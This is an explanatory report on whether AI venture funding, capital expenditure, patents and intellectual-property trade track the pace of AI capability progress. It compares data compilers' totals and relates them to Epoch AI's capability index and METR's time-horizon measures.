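# Investment, patents and trade in AI intellectual property as indicators of the pace of AI progress

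## What are these indicators, and what would it take for them to track AI progress?

Investment, patents and trade in intellectual property are three economic measures of activity in artificial intelligence (AI), and governments, companies and forecasters often use them to judge how fast the technology is developing. Investment is the money put into AI companies and their equipment. A patent gives its owner a temporary legal monopoly on an invention, and patent offices publish applications, so anyone can count them. Trade in intellectual property covers the royalties, licence fees and similar payments that a company collects from customers abroad for the use of its inventions.

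Three reports from 2024 became standard references for these measures, though newer data have since superseded them. CB Insights, a market-data company, totalled the private funding of AI companies. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, counted inventions in generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. The World Trade Organization (WTO) examined how AI changes international trade and how trade policy affects AI.

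Readers usually want such figures to show the pace of AI progress, which is the rate at which the abilities of the best AI systems improve. The AI industry can double in size without any such improvement, for example when ten thousand firms adopt an existing model.

### One invention, from funding to export

Imagine a young company in Toronto whose researchers believe they can cut the cost of training a language model by a third. In January it raises $300 million in venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in exchange for shares. Funding databases record the deal within weeks, before the company has invented anything, and class it as a mega-round because it exceeds $100 million.

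The company hires researchers and rents computing power. To serve such customers, a cloud provider buys chips and builds data centres, and records the cost as capital expenditure (a company's own spending on lasting assets). By October the method works, and the company trains a model with it. Capability measures, such as benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a score), can be used only once this model exists.

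The company can then apply for a patent, and the application typically becomes public 18 months after filing, or it can keep the method as a trade secret, in which case nothing appears in the patent record. Either way, it starts selling access to the model, and revenue appears in its accounts. If a German manufacturer pays for a licence, Canada's balance-of-payments statistics should record the fee under charges for the use of intellectual property. If the company instead lets anyone download the model for free, the German manufacturer gets the same abilities, but the trade statistics show no payment.

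Money, chips and researchers are input indicators, since they measure what goes into AI development. Patents, products, revenue and exports are output indicators. Either kind can be a leading indicator, which moves before the thing it tracks, or a lagging one, which moves after it, because outputs also influence later inputs. The Toronto investors, for example, may have invested in January because a rival's model impressed them in November. If so, the funding figure lags that advance, even though the money pays for the next one.

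### Level, rate and acceleration

How capable AI is, how fast it is improving and whether that improvement is speeding up are separate things, like a car's position, speed and acceleration. The invented figures below show how easily a growing series can mislead readers about whether progress is speeding up.

| Year | Money invested ($ billion) | Capability index if progress is steady | If progress is slowing | If progress is accelerating |
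|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 110 | 116 | 104 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 128 | 112 |
| 4 | 80 | 130 | 136 | 124 |
| 5 | 160 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

In all three cases, investment doubles every year and the index rises from 100 to 140. The yearly gain stays at 10 points in the steady case, falls from 16 to 4 in the slowing case and rises from 4 to 16 in the accelerating case. Nobody could tell from the investment column alone whether progress was steady, slowing or accelerating.

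The steady column is roughly what we should expect if every doubling of investment adds the same number of points, so that capability C = a + k·log(I), where I is investment and a and k are constants. If I grows at a constant percentage rate g, C rises by a constant k·g each year. Investment then has to keep multiplying to hold the pace level, and progress accelerates only if the growth rate of investment goes up. The assumption is crude, partly because it ignores better algorithms, but the real figures have a similar shape. The computing power of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, while the main capability index has risen by something closer to a fixed number of points a year.

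### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

A single benchmark doesn't stay a good measure of AI progress for long. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Capability plainly rose in those eight months, but it is harder to say by how much, because scores near 0% cannot separate weak models from slightly better ones, a score of 100% leaves no room for further gains, and about 30 points of the result depended on the setup.

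The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a related index from mathematics tests, in which the chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)). θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. The ECI fits S-shaped curves to whole benchmarks in much the same way. Because neighbouring generations of models share tests, the fit can compare models that have no test in common.

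Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a steeper slope means faster progress, but a slope is meaningful only in comparison with another.

The highest score that Bogaart and colleagues reported on 11 November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That was above the level predicted by the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The previous leader was GPT-6 Astra at 166, as Lee noted in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023, so the average gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 was about 14 points a year. The gain from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2 was 24 points in about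 15 months, or about 19 a year.

Those two averages need some care because each rests on two models and the scores change. An older table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 125.8, with an uncertainty range from 114.6 to 132.7. Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the underlying statistical model. The difference between a score published in 2025 and one published in 2026 may therefore reflect revisions to the scale as well as progress.

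### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the times of their successful attempts to set each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, not that it runs unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

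Horizons have grown exponentially, so it is natural to state their growth rate as a doubling time, and acceleration means a shorter doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

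*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The tasks differ from those behind January's figure of 89 days, and the span of models may too, so the longer doubling time doesn't show a slowdown.

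For measuring pace, it helps that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than their level. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

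Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, unlike degrees Celsius. If so, benchmarks can rank models, but any claim about "exponential" progress or "hitting the wall" depends on the choice of scale. Lewis is right that any claim of "acceleration" needs to specify a scale. The practical answer is to check whether measures built in different ways change slope at about the same time.

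Both measures also favour work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's update, models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. So the pace measured here is for well-specified technical tasks, and AI may be improving at a different pace on messier work.

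### When the pace changed

Judging whether an economic series leads or lags AI progress requires dated changes in capability, and the capability measures provide a few. Epoch AI places a break in April 2024, after which the best ECI score grew about 90% faster. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site, gives the slopes as 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after. Growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI connects both changes with reasoning models and with reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and reward. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI's o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI break. Dates like April 2024 are best read as accurate only to the year.

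In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration more strictly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and scored them on how well they predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. These were best described by two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

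The pace may have changed again since. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the rate of progress did not change. Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models favours a faster rate. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

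### Why use economic series at all

One reason to use investment, patent and trade data is that direct measures of AI capability cover only short periods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR's record starts only in 2019. Patent and trade records go back decades and cover most of the world, including countries that have never trained a leading model. Dollar totals also have no ceiling, and they have the constant unit that Lewis finds missing from capability scores, although it measures spending rather than capability.

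Another reason to look at investment comes from Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, who count it among the inputs with real predictive signal because it reflects "informed bets" by people who stand to lose money. Whether these investors know anything that the capability trend does not already show is an empirical question.

### Three tests

The same three tests apply to every indicator. The first is whether it measures progress. A good indicator would change if the best models began to improve twice as fast while the industry stayed the same size, but not if thousands of firms raised money to build products on last year's model.

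A leading indicator changes before AI capability does, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Publication delay also matters, because an indicator that leads in principle could still be published too late for forecasters to use. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double five times in the 18 months between a patent application and its publication, a 32-fold increase.

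One test of an economic indicator is whether it improves a forecast that already uses the capability trend. Extending the trend line has sometimes worked without such indicators. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted, without funding data, that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The baseline forecast of capability is C(t) = a + b·t, and the rival forecast adds a term c·x(t − d), where x is the economic series and d is its lead in time. The extra term is worth including only if it reduces the error on data that was not used to fit either forecast, which is how Epoch AI compared its curves. A high correlation between the indicator and capability is not enough, because any two series that both rose after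 2022 will correlate.

The baseline still leaves errors that an indicator could remove. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes raising that to 24 in case the trend had steepened, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66, and the forecast already looked too low. By November the figure was about a working week. To pass the third test, funding, patent or royalty data available that January would have had to point to that higher figure.

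## How much money is going into AI, and why do the totals disagree?

Estimates of investment in private AI companies in 2025 range from $211 billion to $259 billion. No official register of these deals exists, so the totals come from commercial data firms, including CB Insights, Crunchbase, PitchBook and Preqin, which each build a database of funding rounds and sell access to it. Their figures also imply very different growth rates, which is a bigger problem than the dollar gap for anyone judging the pace of AI progress.

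### How a funding database is built

A data firm first has to find the deals. CB Insights searches regulatory filings, press releases, social media, news sites and the websites of companies and investors. The filings include Form D, a notice that US companies file after selling shares privately. Some deals appear in none of these places at first. Beauhurst, which covers British companies, also uses the forms they file when they issue new shares, and it leaves the amount blank if neither the press nor a form gives one.

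Small deals are the easiest to miss, though they barely affect the dollar total. The median AI deal in 2025 was only $5 million, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, while the five largest deals brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of all the money. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics.)

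The totals also depend on which companies count as AI companies. The OECD takes its deals from Preqin and combines Preqin's own categories with an automated keyword search of company descriptions. Once a company qualifies, everything it raises counts as AI funding, whatever it spends the money on. The ten largest AI deals of early 2026 in CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) include $16 billion for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and $1.8 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships. Other analysts, such as the consultancy Bain, use narrower definitions. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put AI at a little more than a quarter of the world's venture funding in 2025, compared with 48% for CB Insights and 61% for the OECD.

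Deals are hard to date because investors often pay for a large round in instalments. S&P Global counted all of OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 in the first quarter, which brought its total for generative AI to almost $48 billion. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, a column on the news site The Information, counted only $10 billion of the round and arrived at $18.8 billion for the same quarter.

CB Insights' rule is to count only money that changes hands in the quarter, but it seems to have applied the rule to OpenAI late. The mid-2025 figures in freewritings.law's *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025) imply that CB Insights was then counting $68.8 billion raised by AI companies in the first quarter. By January 2026 it had cut that figure to $41.1 billion and listed a separate $22.5 billion payment from SoftBank to OpenAI in October.

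Finally, each firm decides what to leave out. CB Insights excludes loans, government grants, buyouts and money that depends on a company reaching a future milestone. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion, of which $7.5 billion was payment for shares. CB Insights counted the $7.5 billion, while the accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted the full $20 billion.

CB Insights also excludes money raised by companies listed on a stock exchange, and this exclusion is about to matter much more. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that SpaceX had bought xAI for $250 billion shortly before its own stock-market listing in June, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public. Once a frontier developer lists its shares, CB Insights no longer counts the money it raises. Its total for AI funding could then fall sharply in a year when the frontier developers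 spend more than ever.

These databases exclude the internal budgets of established companies. Alphabet could double its spending on Gemini, its family of AI models, without changing the venture totals. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) also omits these budgets and warns that its figures therefore understate total spending.

### The rival totals

Crunchbase's annual totals below come from TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). PitchBook's recent totals come from Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. All figures are in billions of dollars.

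| Compiler | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | 65.6 | 100.4 (first figure) | 225.8 | 226.2 (first figure) |
| Crunchbase | 65 | 114 | 211 | 242 |
| PitchBook | – | about 97 (apparently US only) | 254.4 | 255.5 |
| Dealroom | – | 110 | – | – |
| OECD, from Preqin | 123.6 | – | 258.7 | – |

For 2025 the highest total is 23% above the lowest, which is tolerable given how many judgements go into each. Even totals from the same compiler can differ by several per cent. PitchBook's first figures for 2025, reported in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, put AI's share at 52.7% of $512 billion, or about $270 billion, some $15 billion more than its total in the table.

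The disagreement over 2023 is more troubling. The OECD's figure for that year is almost twice as high as the other two, so AI funding doubled between 2023 and 2025 in its data but more than tripled in CB Insights' and Crunchbase's. The trends since 2021 differ even more. In CB Insights' data, AI funding roughly doubled from $114.9 billion in 2021 to $225.8 billion in 2025. In the OECD's, it started at $257.3 billion in 2021, fell, and had only just returned to that level by 2025. Somebody who fitted capability scores to the OECD series would conclude that AI improved enormously over four years with no net increase in annual venture funding, while somebody who used CB Insights' series would find the two rising together.

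Different definitions of an AI company probably explain most of the disagreement. The OECD's largest AI category from 2012 to 2022 was mobility and autonomous vehicles, which drew $147.4 billion before investors lost interest. A broad definition includes many such companies, so the decline in their funding offsets the growth in funding for language-model developers. This offset is smaller under a narrow definition. Bain's AI share of venture funding rose from 7% in 2023 to more than 25% in 2025, while CB Insights' share, which started much higher, only doubled.

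The AI label may also be becoming less useful for distinguishing AI investment from other investment. AI companies took 82.7% of the money in US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). With a share that high, a chart of US AI funding would look much like a chart of all US venture funding.

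### Totals that change after publication

CB Insights' total for private AI funding in 2024 grew by 24% after the year had ended. The first figure was $100.4 billion, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Private AI Firms Raised a Record $100.4B in 2024*. It rose to $104.7 billion by mid-2025 and to $108.0 billion that autumn, the figure in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024's Record Total of $108B*. The January 2026 edition of CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) raised it to $114.4 billion, and the quarterly figures in the April edition add up to $124.3 billion.

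CB Insights lowered its total for 2025 from $225.8 billion in January 2026 to $217.4 billion in April, so users can't reliably correct a first figure by scaling it up. The fourth-quarter figure fell by $11.7 billion, from $83.2 billion to $71.5 billion, and small upward revisions to the other three quarters offset part of that drop. Finding missed deals can only add money, so CB Insights probably moved, reduced or reclassified at least one very large round.

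The number of deals is even less reliable when first published. In January 2026, CB Insights counted 1,550 AI deals for the last quarter of 2025. Its newsletter that month, *AI of the tiger* (2026), rated AI deal activity "Not" in its "Hot or Not" feature because the count had fallen below the quarterly levels of 2024. By April, the count for the same quarter was 2,076, higher than in any quarter of 2024. The apparent drop was mostly due to a delay in finding small deals.

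PitchBook warns in its *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* that it keeps adjusting its historical data, which makes comparison with earlier reports difficult. A fair test of whether funding predicts AI progress therefore has to use the figures as they stood at the time. Today's figures for 2024, for example, include $24 billion in revisions that nobody had in January 2025, so they can't fairly test whether funding predicted AI progress in 2025.

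### The missing generative AI money

The OECD put venture investment in generative AI at $35.3 billion in 2025, about 14% of all AI venture capital. But CB Insights counted $86.3 billion raised by just three generative AI companies: OpenAI ($41 billion), Anthropic ($32.5 billion) and xAI ($12.8 billion).

Most of the difference comes from how companies are classified. The OECD's largest AI category in 2025 was "IT infrastructure and hosting", at $109.3 billion. The name suggests data centres, but the category includes the model developers Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as companies such as Databricks, which sells data-processing software. The generative AI label may be separate from the industry category, so that a company could have both, but the amounts make that unlikely. OpenAI's $41 billion alone is larger than the whole generative AI total. If that total included Anthropic's funding,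 all other generative AI companies in the world would have raised less than $3 billion between them.

S&P Global counts the big model developers as generative AI companies. Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, reported that generative AI companies raised $73.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. S&P Global later reported that they raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about double the total for 2025. This implies a 2025 total of roughly $109 billion, three times the OECD's figure.

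The OECD's generative AI figure leaves out most of the money that pays for the most capable generative models. Funding for companies that develop large language models is a better indicator of the pace of AI progress. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2026) put this funding at $93.1 billion in 2025, or 41% of all AI funding. It is still a proxy, because the developers spend part of the money on sales staff and on serving existing customers.

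### What a few rounds do to a quarter

AI funding in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025. CB Insights now puts first-quarter funding at $237.6 billion, and other estimates range from $221 billion in PYMNTS's *AI Startups Raised $221 Billion in Q1* to PitchBook's $255.5 billion. Funding fell by 37% to $149.5 billion in the second quarter, according to CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026).

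Whether investors really pulled back in the second quarter depends on how many of the largest deals we exclude. Without OpenAI's $122 billion, first-quarter funding was $115.6 billion. Without Anthropic's $65 billion, raised in rounds of $50 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion, second-quarter funding was $84.5 billion, still a 27% fall. But without the five largest rounds in each quarter, funding rose slightly, from about $60 billion to $65 billion.

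Mega-rounds made up 6% of the second quarter's deals and $132.5 billion of its money. The other 94% of deals shared the remaining $17.0 billion. The table below separates out mega-rounds in the same way for earlier periods, using the figures CB Insights published first so that later revisions don't distort the comparison. The first quarter's share of 94% comes from CB Insights' *Lots of AI data*.

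| Period | AI funding per quarter ($ billion) | Share from mega-rounds | Everything else ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (average) | 25.1 | 69% | 7.8 |
| 2025 (average) | 56.5 | 79% | 11.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 226.2 | 94% | 13.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 149.5 | 89% | 17.0 |

The remainder has grown steadily and roughly doubled since 2024, while the headline total has risen sixfold, but unevenly. CB Insights similarly notes that the broader market looks much steadier in the second quarter without the biggest rounds.

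That makes the remainder a good guide to the health of AI start-ups in general, but not to the pace of AI progress, because it leaves out nearly all the money that goes to the companies training the best models. The mega-rounds include that money, but their timing depends on when two or three companies decide to raise funds, and a developer can spend the money from one round over the next two years. A forecaster would do better to track the frontier developers separately and add up their funding over at least a year.

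AI companies raised $102 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 64% of all venture funding, according to the Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). This was down from $242 billion in the first quarter, mainly because there were no rounds as large as the giant ones in the spring. No company raised more than $5 billion in the third quarter, but a record 27 raised at least $1 billion, up from 16 in the second quarter and 14 in the first. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives KPMG's total for all third-quarter venture capital as $170.9 billion, slightly above Crunchbase's $159 billion.

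### Spending that venture capital leaves out

The big cloud companies spend more on AI than venture investors do. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* uses company filings to put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their spending rose from an average of about $147 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 to $201.9 billion in the third quarter, about twice what AI start-ups raised worldwide in that quarter. Venture funding fell in both the second and third quarters.

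Capital expenditure has the advantage as an indicator that companies report it within weeks of the quarter's end and rarely have to revise it. It also tracks computing power more closely than funding rounds do, because the money buys chips and data centres directly. However, the filings do not separate AI data centres from others, and the total covers only four American companies. Some of the chips are used to serve more users of existing models, so the spending reflects the size of the industry as well as the pace of progress.

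The ticker adds the two flows together, for a running total of about $1.78 trillion since the start of 2025, but this counts some dollars twice. Amazon, for example, invested in OpenAI's $122 billion round, and developers spend much of what they raise on renting computing power, so the same money can be counted first as venture funding and again when a cloud company spends it on a data centre.

National accounts cover a wider range of spending. They include capital formation, which is what an economy spends on assets that last more than a year, including intangible ones such as software, databases and research. If a bank's own programmers build an AI system to detect fraud, statisticians should record its cost as investment in software, even though the project involves no venture investor and perhaps no new data centre.

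An experimental OECD estimate puts AI-related capital formation in the European Union at up to €294 billion in 2023. The OECD calls this about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI companies raised worldwide that year, but it appears to have divided euros by dollars. At the exchange rate of the time, the ratio is closer to 2.6. AI companies in the EU raised only $15.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, so if the estimate is even roughly right, venture capital data leave out nearly all of what Europe spends on AI. The "up to" matters because the total depends on how much ordinary spending on software and data is counted as AI.

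WIPO's estimates of intangible investment are broader still. They total several trillion dollars a year and include brands, design and companies' organisational know-how, but don't list AI separately. Most spending of this kind goes on using AI or on things unrelated to it. Estimates like these are also published late. The OECD published its estimate for 2023 in 2025, by which time METR's time horizons had doubled several times.

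## Does investment move before AI capability or after it?

Investment moves both before and after AI capability. Developers must pay for computing power before they can train a model, yet one of the steepest rises in AI spending came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Whether an investment series leads or lags capability depends mainly on whose spending it covers.

### How spending becomes capability

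A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power or by using that power more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two: it is the computing power used in AI development, adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a developer that adopts it has in effect ten times as much. For one training run,

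E = S × P × A

where E is effective compute, S is the money spent, P is the computing power that each dollar buys, and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in the starting year. Since the three factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI reports (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). Some of that agreement is luck, since the training compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023.

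Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold growth a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run this year and all three factors grow at these rates. Next year it spends $350 million, which buys 5.2 times as much computing power. Its methods are also ten times as efficient, so it has 52 times as much effective compute. If it spent only $100 million again, it would still have 15 times as much.

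Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product. Spending's share is log(3.5)/log(52), or about 32%. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, this is also spending's share of the gain in capability. The share depends heavily on the uncertain third factor, as the table shows (percentages are rounded).

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from spending | Share from better chips | Share from algorithms |
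|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3× | 16× | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 10× | 52× | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 50× | 261× | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Several estimates fall near the 3× row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply growth of about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on the least computing power that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. This is a good measure of how quickly followers can catch up, but it relies on very few models at each level. Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's overview, notes that fits of this kind have occasionally produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

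Part of the progress attributed to algorithms in the table also depended on money. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other innovations contributed less than another factor of ten. Much of the remaining gap comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that couldn't afford large runs would have missed most of that benefit.

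Developers buy efficiency more directly when they pay for better training data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, and it suspects that better data explains most of the measured software progress. The spending shares in the table therefore understate the full effect of money.

### From a funding round to a trained model

A developer can turn new funding into computing power within months by renting chips that are already running. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The centre has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison.

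New chips take longer. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware, though by the end of that year it needed only weeks. A new building adds much more time. Colossus took 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts typical lead times for such projects at one to two years. For the largest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The developer then has to run experiments, train the model and test it.

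The forecasting term c·x(t − d) assumes a single lead time d, but money invested in one quarter affects AI capability over several years. The average delay also changes with the mix of renting computing capacity and building it. A gigawatt site now takes about 2.1 years to build, long enough for METR's time horizons to double seven times at their latest reported rate.

### What the chip data show

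The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to an October 2026 analysis by Juniewicz and You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

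We can split the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of new chips in the same way as training compute. Dividing it by the 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar leaves growth in chip spending of about 68% a year, so spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* separately finds that the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown at almost the same rate, 70% a year, since March 2023.

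These averages hide large swings. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total computing performance of the chips sold in a quarter by their total price. This measure rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Spending alone therefore greatly understates the growth in computing power in 2025. The quarterly figures add up to 63% more spending on AI chips than in 2024, but buyers got about three times as much computing power because each dollar bought 91% more performance.

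Chip growth slowed in 2024, the year the ECI began to rise faster. The 2023 surge could have caused the faster progress after a delay of about a year. But the faster progress continued through 2025 and 2026, long after the surge ended. This suggests other causes, such as reasoning models or frontier developers getting a larger share of the chips.

### A fifty-year production function

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied a much longer record. They treated AI research as economists treat a factory, with a production function that turns inputs into output:

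Y = B × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output in a given year, K is the stock of computing equipment measured by its performance, L is the number of researchers and B is overall productivity. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when computing power rises by 1%.

Douglas and Verstyuk built the computing series from official US data on investment in computers, dividing it by the price of computing performance and subtracting depreciation. They counted computer systems analysts and computer scientists in US census data as researchers. They compared the model with six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, the ratings of chess programs, a language-modelling benchmark, an image-recognition benchmark and their own index, which combines results from 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

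They derived α from labour's share of value added rather than fitting it to any of these measures. In the US research and development industry, about 80% of value added goes to employees. In a competitive market that share should equal labour's exponent, which leaves α = 0.2 for computing. Doubling computing power then raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%.

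Computing power doubled about every two years, but papers and patents doubled only every ten. The model explains this difference with an exponent of 0.2, which means computing power must double five times for output to double once. The model's fit (R², where 1 is perfect) ranges from 0.66 for image recognition to 0.93 for patents.

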